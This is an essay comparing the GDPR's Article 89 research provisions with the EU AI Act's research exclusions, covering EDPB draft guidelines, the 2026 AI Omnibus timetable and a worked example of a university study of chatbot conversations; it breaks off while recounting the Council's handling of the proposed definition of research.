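# Does Article 89 of the GDPR offer a workable model for a research exemption in the EU AI Act?

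## Two laws and two ways of exempting research

Article 89 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, lets researchers depart from some of the law's rules if they adopt safeguards for the people whose data they use. The AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, instead leaves some research outside its scope altogether, with almost no conditions and no definition of scientific research. Both are research exemptions in the broad sense that they free research from legal duties. But the two laws do quite different things, and whether the GDPR's kind of exemption would work in the AI Act depends first on that difference.

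Suppose a team at a European university wants to study how language models deceive their users. The team downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and fine-tunes it by training it further on a small set of examples until it lies in ways the team can measure. Some of the examples come from real conversations with a commercial chatbot. People tell chatbots their names, illnesses and quarrels at work, so the team holds personal data and has to ask whether the GDPR allows this use. The team has also made a model that misleads people by design, so it has to ask whether the AI Act places duties on the model's maker.

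The answers under the two laws can differ. If the team used invented dialogues instead of the chat logs, most of the GDPR question would disappear, but the AI Act question would not change. The GDPR would still apply if the team used the real logs and kept the model in the laboratory, though it would then probably have no obligations under the AI Act.

### What each law governs

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs the processing of personal data, which means nearly anything one can do with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. In the example, that is normally the university. A controller needs a legal ground, must tell people how it uses their data, and may process only what the purpose requires (the rule of data minimisation). It must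 also respond when people ask to see, correct or erase their data. These duties apply whatever the technology. Language models can memorise and reproduce passages of their training text, so deleting the logs after training does not always end the controller's duties.

The AI Act is closer to a product safety law. It regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts into four levels. The top level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. The next covers high-risk uses, such as exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring, which carry the heaviest requirements. Some other systems must meet transparency duties, and the rest have almost no duties. The Act protects people whether or not they supplied any data. In the deception project, the GDPR protects the people who wrote the chat logs, while the AI Act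 protects those who might later talk to the model.

Who owes what under the AI Act turns on a handful of defined terms, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in their current wording:

- A **provider** develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name.
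- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.
- **Placing on the market** is the first supply of a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge.
- **Putting into service** is the supply of a system for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose.

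These definitions can cover work done inside a laboratory. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for machine-learning researchers, Wernick and Meding (2026) point out that a model becomes part of an AI system once someone adds a component such as a user interface, and that "putting into service" includes in-house use within a research institution. On that reading, the deception team could become a provider once it adds a chat window to its model and starts its own experiments. Its obligations would depend on the risk category, but without some research exemption, ordinary laboratory work would fall under the Act.

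The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, usually trained on very large amounts of data, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and familiar chatbots run on them. Their providers must, among other things, document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most capable count as models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Providers of such models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A general-purpose model as such can be placed on the market but not put into service, because the Act's definition of putting into service covers only systems.

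The GDPR continues to apply even where the AI Act exempts research. Under Article 2(7), the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two special provisions. The Act excludes research before market release but requires it to follow applicable Union law. Under Recital 25 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), all research should also meet recognised ethical and professional standards. (A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation, but creates no duties by itself.) So the university cannot answer a question about its chat logs by pointing out that its model is exempt from the AI Act.

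### A derogation and a scope exclusion

Article 89 of the GDPR works as a derogation, which permits departures from particular rules while the rest of the law still applies. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the AI Act are scope exclusions, which place certain systems, models and activities outside the law entirely. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that exist only for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.

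Under a derogation, the researcher remains subject to the law. The university in the example is still a controller, a data protection authority can still demand to see its records, and the relief extends only to the rules that the derogation names. If the safeguards are missing, the university loses that relief and has to follow the ordinary rules. Under a scope exclusion, there is nothing of this sort to check, because the team has no duties under the AI Act while the exclusion lasts. When it ends, every duty for that kind of system or model can apply at once. For a high-risk system, as Wernick and Meding describe it, that means a risk management system for the product's whole life, data governance, technical documentation and fail-safe plans, with fines of up to €15 million for breaches.

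Much therefore depends on what counts as research, and EU law gives little guidance. Wyber (2026) observes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU instrument currently defines research in its operative provisions. This gap does less harm in the GDPR. If an authority interprets "research" broadly there, the people in the data set lose some of their rights but keep the safeguards, whereas a broad reading of the AI Act's exclusions removes all of the Act's protection. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text* that a company could exploit the exclusions by structuring its work as research and development while it had a particular use in mind.

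The exclusion still has a considerable advantage for researchers because it requires no paperwork. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, budget and expertise to meet the Act's requirements. A derogation would exempt them from some rules but give them others to learn. For a laboratory of five people, the exclusion may therefore be worth more than a derogation whose conditions take a lawyer to interpret.

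However, an exclusion also removes any permissions that the law contains, which is a less obvious disadvantage. Article 4a of the AI Act, which is structured much like a GDPR derogation, allows providers and deployers to process special categories of personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be insufficient for the task. The provider or deployer must apply state-of-the-art security measures, including pseudonymisation, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A team whose model falls outside the Act can hardly rely on this permission and would have to find its authority to use such data in the GDPR. Article 4a is also evidence that the legislators could write a permission with safeguards into the AI Act.

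Both laws must respect Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees that scientific research is free of constraint and requires respect for academic freedom. Recital 25 of the AI Act gives freedom of science as a reason for the Act's exclusions. But the Charter also protects personal data, in Article 8, and it permits limits on most rights if they are provided for by law, are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. It would be hard to argue from Article 13 that research must be free of all conditions, since researchers have worked under the conditions of Article 89 since 2018. Under Article 13, however, anyone who adds conditions to the AI Act's exemption must be able to justify them as proportionate.

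### How the AI Act got its exclusions

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no research exclusion. Wernick and Meding write that the Commission had not examined how the law would affect academic research, and that critics of the early drafts objected to the omission. They count among these critics Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, who responded to the proposal in August 2021 with *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*. Kazim and colleagues, who had also called for an exemption, objected more mildly that the proposal was ambiguous about research, and expected the ambiguity to burden universities and small companies.

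Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU (the member states' half of the legislature) in the second half of 2021, asked national delegations for written comments in October, and eighteen member states replied. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the progress report that followed on 22 November, states that the law should not apply to AI systems and outputs "used for the sole purpose of research and development". The Council's compromise text put this exemption in Articles 2(6) and 2(7) and a new Recital 12a. The recital, which Kazim and colleagues quote, already contained the condition that survives in the final Act, that to be exempt a system must be both developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Later negotiators extended it from AI systems to AI models.

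The sole-purpose test is older than the rules on general-purpose models, the kind that most safety research now concerns. The compromise text that contained the test imposed no duties on a system merely for being general-purpose, and negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models later. The test seems written for a system with one use, but the deception team's model can still translate, write code and plan a holiday, and someone else built most of it for such tasks.

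### Which duties apply in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two packages of amendments with confusingly similar names. The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other data laws. The AI Omnibus, officially the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amends the AI Act, and only this second package has become law. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, in terms already agreed with the Council. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bears the date of 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. (The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, has the two institutions adopting it on 29 May, which the Parliament's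 own record of its June vote contradicts.)

The AI Omnibus amended Article 2 but left the research exclusions in paragraphs 6 and 8 unchanged. It rewrote paragraph 2, on products under separate sectoral laws, and paragraph 7, on data protection, and added paragraph 13 to reduce overlap with product legislation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that they mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo's criticism is about the burden on high-risk systems, but it also applies to research, since neither exclusion changed.

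The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the research exclusions; the first eight prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; governance; penalties, except fines on those providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties of Article 50; fines on providers of general-purpose models |
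| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI-generated non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), and for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit |
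| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I |

The last two rows show the postponement. The AI Omnibus delayed the Annex III requirements by sixteen months and the Annex I requirements by twelve, largely because the technical standards explaining how companies can comply were late. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard by October 2026. The delay does not cover the transparency duties in Article 50, which, as the law firm Cobalt stresses, have applied since 2 August 2026.

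The ninth prohibition, which dates from 2 December, covers child sexual abuse material. It directly affects safety research, because testers can check whether a model produces such material only by trying to make it do so. The legislators addressed this in the rule itself, which does not apply where national law recognises a defence for those who act with a right to do so. Recital 13 of the AI Omnibus gives as examples red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and evaluation, when done to assess compliance with the ban.

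Under the Act's timetable, if the deception team wrongly believed itself exempt, it could already be subject to the prohibitions, the transparency duties and, if it counted as the provider of a general-purpose model, the duties of such a provider. By contrast, the high-risk requirements could not apply to a team that studies software for scoring exams before December 2027.

The Digital Omnibus would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, when the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). In late November, Science Europe was still urging amendments ahead of the negotiations in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*. Until the Council and the Parliament agree, researchers work with Article 89 as legislators wrote it in 2016.

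## What Article 89 relaxes and what it asks in return

Article 89 alone relaxes very little. Its first paragraph requires safeguards, above all keeping data to a minimum. Its second paragraph lets EU or national lawmakers limit some rights of the people whose data is used. The other relaxations are scattered through the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), and each refers back to the safeguards in Article 89(1). Lawyers who call "Article 89" a research exemption usually mean all of these provisions together.

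The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives the fullest reading of these provisions in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The guidelines are still a consultation draft, so details may change.

| Provision | Ordinary rule | What changes for research | Needs a further law? |
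|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | Data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one | Research counts as compatible | No |
| Article 5(1)(e) | Identifiable data may last only as long as the purpose requires | Longer storage, if solely for research | No |
| Article 9(2)(j) | No processing of special categories, such as health data | A law may permit it | Yes |
| Article 14(5)(b) | A controller that obtains data from elsewhere must inform the people concerned | No individual notice where it is impossible, disproportionate or would defeat the research | No |
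| Article 17(3)(d) | People can have their data erased on certain grounds | The controller may refuse if erasure would defeat the research | No |
| Article 21(6) | A controller must normally stop when someone objects | It may continue if a public-interest task requires the data | No |
| Article 89(2) | People can see, correct and restrict the use of their data, and object to it | A law may limit these rights | Yes |

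### The relaxations that apply directly

Most research projects on existing data start with the rule on reuse. A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must normally check that it is compatible with the original one by considering how the two purposes compare, the context, the kind of data, the likely consequences and the safeguards. It can skip this check for research, which is presumed compatible. The EDPB adds that when one organisation passes data to another for research, neither has to make the check. The presumption doesn't cover reusing research data for other purposes, so a company that wants to turn such data into a product must still make the check.

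The presumption also does not settle whether the processing has a legal ground. Recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that compatible reuse needs no new legal ground. The EDPB takes the more cautious view that a controller may often keep relying on the original ground but must check that it still fits. The original ground may well not fit where people consented to something narrower, or where the controller first collected the data under a legal obligation.

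Longer storage has a similar limit. In the EDPB's view, a controller must name at least an area of research, not just "research" in general, and explain how it expects to use the data there. It doesn't need a complete plan. A controller can usually keep data after a project so that others can verify the results.

The exception from the duty to inform people covers only controllers that obtained the data from someone else. A company that collected data from its own customers must tell them before it reuses the data for research, and may use public notices instead only if it cannot reach them with reasonable effort. If a controller received the data from someone else, the size of the data set can make notifying each person disproportionate, but the EDPB rules this out if the controller can easily obtain a large number of contact details. Even an exempt controller should publish the information,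 for example on a website.

A different condition applies to objections. People can object to processing, for reasons to do with their own situation, when the controller relies on a public-interest task or its legitimate interests. A research controller may refuse if it needs the data for a task carried out for reasons of public interest. The EDPB extends this to private bodies whose legitimate interest coincides with a public one. It still expects the controller to consider the objector's circumstances, such as a rare disease that may make them recognisable even in coded data.

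### The relaxations that need another law

Articles 9(2)(j) and 89(2) take effect only through EU or national legislation, so a university cannot invoke either without it. They cover the matters on which researchers most often want relief.

Special categories also include religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and the EDPB counts information that could be used to infer them. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. A law that makes an exception for research must be proportionate and itself provide specific protections. Where no such law exists, the researcher can ask for explicit consent or use what people have manifestly made public. The second route is narrow. It covers a politician's public posts but not a photograph that a friend uploaded.

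Article 89(2) allows a law to limit the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection. (The EDPB's draft also lists Article 19, the duty to tell recipients about corrections and deletions, but the regulation includes that article only in its separate list for public archives.) Since countries have used these options differently, participants in the same study can have more rights in one member state than in another. Under Article 89(4), if the processing also serves another purpose, these limits apply only to the research.

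### "Render impossible or seriously impair"

Three of the provisions, on information, erasure and the rights in Article 89(2), allow an exception where the right or duty is likely to "render impossible or seriously impair" the objectives of the research. Inconvenience does not meet this threshold. Only the rule on informing people has a separate ground based on effort. Article 89(2) also requires the limit on the right to be necessary for the research.

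The EDPB regards the threshold as high and wants controllers to judge each erasure request on its own facts. Erasing one person's data will rarely matter in a study of many thousands of people, but it may in a study of a dozen or in an ongoing study that follows a trend over years.

Two of the EDPB's examples show what meets the threshold. In one, an institute studies the development history of an open-source program, and a developer who has changed first names asks it to delete an entry under the old name. The institute may refuse because it needs an accurate record of who did what. In the other, researchers study reports of suspected child abuse. They do not have to inform the alleged abusers, who would "inevitably" object and so ruin the study.

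The second example is uncomfortable because it implies that the more people would object, the stronger the case for not telling them. The EDPB responds with stronger safeguards, including ethics approval, secure storage and limited retention, and warns controllers against using the exceptions routinely. A researcher who relied on this example would still need a better justification than the possibility that some participants might refuse.

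### What stays in force

A controller doing research still needs a legal ground under Article 6. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks, so a public university will normally use the ground for public-interest tasks, which must be based on EU or national law. A private laboratory can use legitimate interests if these outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB allows both commercial and non-commercial research to carry considerable weight in that balance.

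The controller must also keep the data secure, design the processing to protect people, and appoint a data protection officer where the law requires one. Under the principle of accountability, it bears the burden of proof, including for whether the project is scientific research (the EDPB proposes a six-factor test for this). If the processing is likely to create a high risk, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them. Large-scale processing of special categories of data always requires one.

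A single measure can satisfy several duties. Restricting data access to research staff, for example, may count both as ordinary security and as an Article 89 safeguard. But when a controller relies on legitimate interests, the EDPB counts a measure in the controller's favour in the balancing test only if it goes beyond what the GDPR already requires.

### The safeguards in order

The procedure under Article 89(1) starts with a risk analysis or an impact assessment. The EDPB wants researchers to consider the amount and kind of data they hold, whether they will combine it with other data, who might re-identify people, and what publication could reveal. Besides privacy, they should consider discrimination, stigma and damage to reputation, both for participants and for their families and friends.

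Article 89(1) requires researchers to use anonymous data if such data would serve the research. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data are anonymous if no one can be identified by any means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but anonymising personal data is itself processing and needs a legal ground.

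If anonymous data are not enough, the researcher should pseudonymise the data by replacing identifiers with codes and storing the key separately and securely. Pseudonymised data are still personal data. Article 89(1) mentions pseudonymisation only as a measure that safeguards "may include", but the EDPB makes it the default because it also serves data minimisation. Researchers should use directly identifiable data only as a last resort, where strictly necessary and proportionate. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the draft, sums this up in a question for researchers: "Can we achieve our research goals without knowing exactly who these individuals are?"

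The boundary between anonymous and pseudonymised data is changing. Consultation on the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation closed on 30 October 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what means of identifying people each is likely to have. A university that receives coded records and has no realistic way to get the key might therefore hold anonymous data, while the sender holds personal data. The Digital Omnibus could also affect this boundary. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the Council wants to keep the definition of personal data and add text on pseudonymisation.

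Finally, the researcher adds whatever further measures the risks call for. The EDPB lists seventeen kinds, among them:

- an oversight board, if appropriate with members who represent the participants;
- an unconditional right to object;
- a secure environment in which researchers can analyse data without storing them locally;
- penalties for attempts to re-identify people;
- a guarantee that nobody will use the results to affect the participants.

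None of the seventeen is compulsory in every project, and the draft sets no minimum combination. This flexibility suits a law that covers both dialect surveys and genetics research, but it leaves a small team unsure when it has done enough. The EDPB suggests that codes of conduct for particular fields could give more concrete guidance.

### Where ethics review stands

Article 89 does not mention ethics review, and a researcher can comply with it without going before an ethics committee. The EDPB, however, treats adherence to the field's ethical standards as one indication that a project is scientific research, and it counts approval or oversight by an ethics committee among the seventeen kinds of safeguard. It gives ethics review particular weight when researchers study people without telling them.

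Some national laws make ethics approval compulsory for certain research. Sweden's act on the ethical approval of research involving humans is one, and the EDPB cites it among the laws intended to permit research on special categories of data. In such a country, a team may need an ethics committee's approval before it can lawfully use health data.

Ethics approval does not settle the data protection questions. A committee may require people's consent to take part in a study, but that consent does not automatically meet the GDPR's conditions for consent as a legal ground. The EDPB asks researchers to keep the two requests for consent clearly distinguishable, even on a single form.

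### A worked example: 100,000 chatbot conversations

Suppose the university team from the deception project wants to know how often a commercial chatbot's replies manipulate its users, and whether they do so more often as users keep coming back. The company behind the chatbot agrees to supply 100,000 past conversations from 40,000 users, of whom 36,000 still have accounts. The figures in this example are illustrative.

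The company collected the conversations to run its service. Because research counts as a compatible purpose, neither the company nor the university has to compare the old purpose with the new one. Each still needs a legal ground. The university, a public body, relies on its research task under national law, and the company relies on its legitimate interests.

In a first scan, the team finds 9,000 conversations that touch on health, religion or sexual orientation. The users typed these details in private, so they have not manifestly made them public. In this example, national law permits research on such data if an ethics committee approves, and it also covers the company's disclosure of the data. Without that law, the team would have to obtain explicit consent or drop the conversations. Dropping them could skew the results, since people who confide an illness may be easier to manipulate.

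The university must carry out an impact assessment because it is processing sensitive data on this scale. The main risks it identifies are that a researcher recognises someone, a leak exposes what people said in confidence, and the conversations harm third parties whom the users discuss.

The team then asks whether it could manage without personal data. It can use invented dialogues to train its annotators and test its software. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for private companies, likewise recommends considering synthetic data before collecting real data. But invented dialogues cannot show how often real users encounter manipulation. To see whether it increases over time, the team must also be able to link the same person's conversations, so it needs pseudonymised data.

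Before the transfer, the company replaces each account number with a random code and keeps the key. It removes e-mail addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reduces exact times to the week. Software then replaces names, telephone numbers and street addresses in the text with general words, so that a named sister becomes "my sister". Replacing the sister's name matters because anonymising the person who typed a query leaves the GDPR fully applicable to other people's data within it. The EDPB made this point in comments that its chair sent to the Commission about a plan to make Google share search data (Talus, 2026).

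After the software has run, the company's staff check 1,000 conversations by hand and find 20 that still identify someone, which suggests about 2,000 in the whole set. Another pass would reduce that number, but a combination of town, job and illness can also identify a person. The team should therefore treat the data as personal and must not tell users that their conversations are anonymous.

At the university, a classifier scores all 100,000 conversations and flags 6,000 as possibly manipulative. Researchers read those and a random 2,000 of the rest to estimate how many manipulative conversations the classifier misses. Nobody reads the other 92,000. Four researchers, bound by confidentiality agreements, work in a secure environment from which they can export only statistical tables. The ethics committee reviews the research plan beforehand, and the university's data protection officer advises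 on the impact assessment.

The users' rights then work out as follows.

The duty to inform people still applies almost in full. The team cannot plead disproportionate effort for the 36,000 users who have accounts, because the company can message them and include the university's notice. The team also cannot argue that a notice would spoil the research, because the conversations have already taken place. If the study followed future conversations, a notice might change how people write, and the team would have a case for telling them afterwards. Nobody has usable contact details for the 4,000 former users or for the people whom users mention, so a public notice has to suffice for them.

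The rights to object and to erasure largely still apply as well. If 200 users object and ask for deletion, at an average of two and a half conversations each, the team loses 500 conversations out of 100,000. If those users are a random selection, the margin of error grows by about a quarter of one per cent of its size, which is far from serious impairment. The university should therefore delete the conversations. Because it does not hold the key, its contract with the company must require the company to match each request to a code.

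The answer could change for a smaller part of the study that followed 25 users closely over six months of conversations. Losing one user would remove 4 per cent of the cases and perhaps the only instance of a pattern. The university could more plausibly refuse in this case, if it needs the data for its public-interest task and has considered that user's particular situation. Users keep their full rights of access, correction and restriction unless a national law under Article 89(2) limits them.

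The company would normally have deleted the conversations after a year. The university may hold them until reviewers have examined the published results. It then deletes the 92,000 that nobody read and keeps the 8,000 annotated ones for five more years so that others can verify the findings. Each year, the university checks whether it still needs them.

The team may later want to fine-tune its deceptive model on the 6,000 flagged conversations. That is research too, so the presumption of compatibility applies again, but the team must inform people about the new purpose and reassess the risks, including memorisation. The company may also ask for the annotations to improve its chatbot. That purpose is commercial, so the ordinary compatibility test applies if the annotations still relate to identifiable users.

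## Deciding whether a project is scientific research under the GDPR

The chatbot company in the worked example could not rely on the research rules when improving its product. Many projects are harder to classify. A company may publish a careful study of its own customers, and a university may do what amounts to product testing for a sponsor. The articles of the GDPR mention scientific research but never define it, so each controller has to decide whether its project qualifies. A controller that gets this wrong may already have reused data or refused erasure requests unlawfully.

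### A broad recital and a narrower opinion

Recital 159 is the closest the GDPR comes to defining scientific research. It calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and demonstration, fundamental and applied research, privately funded research, and public health studies conducted in the public interest. Read alone, it would cover a great deal of commercial work, since most software companies develop technology with private money. But the EDPB has maintained since its 2020 guidelines on consent that the term cannot be read more broadly than its common meaning. It takes that meaning to be a research project that follows the methods and ethical standards of its field.

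The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, took a narrower view in *A Preliminary Opinion on data protection and scientific research* in January 2020. The EDPS would apply the special rules only to projects that follow their field's standards of method and ethics, including informed consent, accountability and oversight. The project must also aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing rather than primarily serve private interests. On a strict reading, a drug trial that taught doctors a great deal could fail this test if the company ran it mainly to sell the drug.

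The EDPB's draft guidelines of April 2026 cite the EDPS opinion but do not repeat its condition about primarily private interests. They allow research to also pursue commercial interests, and their first example of genuine research is a drug company's trial of a treatment for a rare disease. The company hires qualified researchers, an ethics committee reviews their plan, and a scientific journal publishes the results. In a later example, a retailer with a "solely" commercial aim fails the test. Much corporate research has a primarily but not solely commercial aim, and the two authorities could disagree about whether it qualifies.

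### The six factors

The EDPB accepts that there is no universally agreed definition of scientific research. It compared existing descriptions, including the European code of conduct for research integrity, the OECD's manual for counting research spending and Recital 25 of the AI Act, and drew six factors from what they share. The last column of the table lists evidence a controller could plausibly offer for each factor.

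| Factor | What the EDPB looks for | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A hypothesis, or a stated objective if the work is exploratory, and a systematic approach | A research plan written beforehand |
| Ethical standards | Protection of participants from harm, respect for their autonomy, consent to take part, oversight | Ethics approval, or a record of how the team followed its field's code |
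| Verifiability and transparency | Methods, data and conclusions open to criticism, normally through peer review; results shared now or later | A paper, a data set, a publication plan |
| Autonomy and independence | Freedom to choose questions and methods and to publish; qualified researchers, or supervision by them | Contracts, publication policy, CVs |
| Aim | Growth of society's general knowledge and wellbeing, possibly alongside commercial interests | The research plan, outside reviews of the project's merit |
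| Contribution | Potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in novel ways | A grant decision, expert review |

If a project meets all six factors, the EDPB presumes that it is scientific research. If it misses any, the controller must justify, and be able to demonstrate, its claim that the project is still research. The more factors the project meets, the more likely that claim is to succeed. The draft sets no minimum number and gives no factor a fixed weight.

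The presumption is of limited help because the controller must first show that the project meets each factor, though it need not then argue about the meaning of "scientific research". The presumption also would not bind a court. The EDPB holds that the term should have a single meaning throughout EU law, which only the Court of Justice can finally settle.

### A start-up, a retailer and a school database

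In the EDPB's AI example, a start-up called GSPM AI wants to study bias in generative models. It applies to a foundation that funds only projects with established methods, ethical review and public results, and that lets the researchers choose their methods and hypotheses. The start-up forms a joint group with a university faculty, which supplies the qualified researchers. The university's ethics board of independent experts reviews the project, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB concludes that this is scientific research, even though the company may also use the results commercially.

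Almost everything that makes this project research comes from outside the company. The foundation's conditions secure the method, independence and publication, while the university supplies ethics review and academic credentials. A start-up that paid for the same study and used only its own staff would have to provide all of this itself, and the example gives it little guidance. The EDPB also reaches its conclusion without discussing the sixth factor, contribution to knowledge, perhaps because it thought a peer-reviewed paper made the contribution obvious.

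The retailer is an easy case because its project meets none of the factors. It analyses online sales to learn which groups of customers buy what, how often they visit and how many return, and it will use the answers in its marketing. Marketing staff do the work, nobody outside the company sees the results, and no independent body reviews the project.

The retailer's project would be much harder to classify if the company also let two university economists use the same sales records to study how shoppers respond to price changes, following their own plan and free to publish the results. Their study could well count as research, while the marketing analysis would remain ordinary commercial processing. The factors therefore apply to each purpose separately, so a company cannot bring all its uses of a data set under the research rules by publishing a paper at the end.

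Another example shows that a project may qualify without meeting every factor. A public agency has a legal duty to make data on pupils available for research. It admits only qualified researchers with a detailed plan, requires them to publish their results, and asks for ethics approval if they want sensitive data. The EDPB regards running this database as processing for scientific research because the access conditions meet "several" of the factors. But legislation set those conditions, and a private company that built a similar database might have more to prove.

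The EDPB also counts preparatory work as scientific research if it has a clear scientific objective. Examples include using contact details to find participants, and filtering, labelling and pseudonymising records before the study starts. This is important for AI research because teams may spend more time preparing a data set than running experiments on it.

### Which factors are hard to judge

An authority can check some of the factors from documents, such as whether the team wrote a research plan before it started, obtained ethics approval, is qualified and published a paper. The aim of a project is harder to establish because organisations usually have several aims. In the start-up example, the EDPB infers the aim partly from the publication of the results, which benefits other researchers. That is sensible, since an authority can observe conduct more easily than motives, but it means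 that whether a team publishes its results affects two factors.

Another difficulty is that the controller has to classify the project before it processes the data, when no results exist. The EDPB allows for this by accepting that the team will share results in future. A controller should therefore record when and how it intends to publish, and review its legal position if the plan changes.

Company researchers will have the most trouble with the fourth factor. Suppose a company that sells a sleep-tracking app employs statisticians with doctorates to study how night shifts affect its users' sleep. They write a plan and an outside ethics board approves it, but the company can veto any publication. The EDPB permits limits on access to results to protect trade secrets or intellectual property. It also quotes the European Charter for Researchers, which recognises that management, budgets and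 legal constraints can restrict a researcher's freedom. So the company can probably choose the general topic and keep its source code private.

A veto over unwelcome findings is a more serious restriction, because the fourth factor includes the freedom to publish. If the company used the veto, the project would also fail on verifiability, and an authority might doubt the project's aim. The company could still argue from the remaining factors, but without the presumption. It would have a much better case if it replaced the veto with a right to delay publication for a fixed period while it checked for trade secrets.

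Independent researchers, by contrast, have no employer who could block a paper, but they may lack a doctorate. Instead of a degree, the EDPB accepts "proven experience or recognition" in the field or supervision by a qualified researcher. Self-taught people with a record of good work should therefore qualify. A newcomer without such a record would need a supervisor or would have to justify the project on the other factors. The EDPB oddly treats qualifications as part of autonomy, even though a doctorate is evidence of competence and little evidence that the researcher is free from outside pressure.

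Independent researchers may also lack access to an ethics committee. The second factor requires adherence to ethical standards, and a committee's approval is only one way to show it. A researcher working alone could follow a recognised code and record their decisions, although an authority might reasonably want more for a study of sensitive data.

### The definition in the Digital Omnibus

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as a new Article 4(38). In the text that Wyber reproduces, the term covers "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research would have to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways. It would also have to aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its area.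 Research with a commercial interest could still qualify.

The main argument for a definition is legal certainty. Without one, as Wyber points out, regulators and courts have to draw the boundary case by case, which already leaves researchers uncertain. A definition could also influence other laws. The Commission is consulting on a copyright exception for research, and the planned European Research Area Act will also need a way to identify research. A court might look to the GDPR's definition when it interprets the AI Act.

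The Commission's wording is close to three of the six factors (aim, contribution and ethical standards). The EDPB drew on the proposal, which it lists among the sources for its guidelines. But the proposed article does not require method, verifiable results or independence.

That omission strengthens the main objection, that the definition would cover commercial AI development. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the network of digital rights groups European Digital Rights (EDRi), called the proposal an attempt to expand the definition of scientific research. Strictly speaking, the GDPR had no definition to expand, and Recital 159 already includes technological development and private funding. But under the proposed definition, a company that trains its next chatbot on its customers' conversations could claim to apply existing knowledge in novel ways and to improve society's wellbeing. It could point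 to some set of ethical principles for AI, and its interest in profit would not disqualify it. Under the six factors, the same company would struggle to qualify if it kept its methods and results secret.

The company would still need a legal ground for the training. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a separate rule, proposed by the Commission, that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, subject to conditions. Qualifying as scientific research would also relax the rules on reuse, storage and erasure. Under a new exception in the package, controllers that collected the data themselves would not have to inform people individually about further research if doing so were impossible, took disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. A broad definition would therefore matter most to companies that already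 hold a lot of data about their users.

### How the Council dropped the definition and brought it back

The member states were at first unwilling to accept the definition. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, was the first compromise on the GDPR changes. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi reports that the draft appeared to have removed the definition, and welcomes the deletion.

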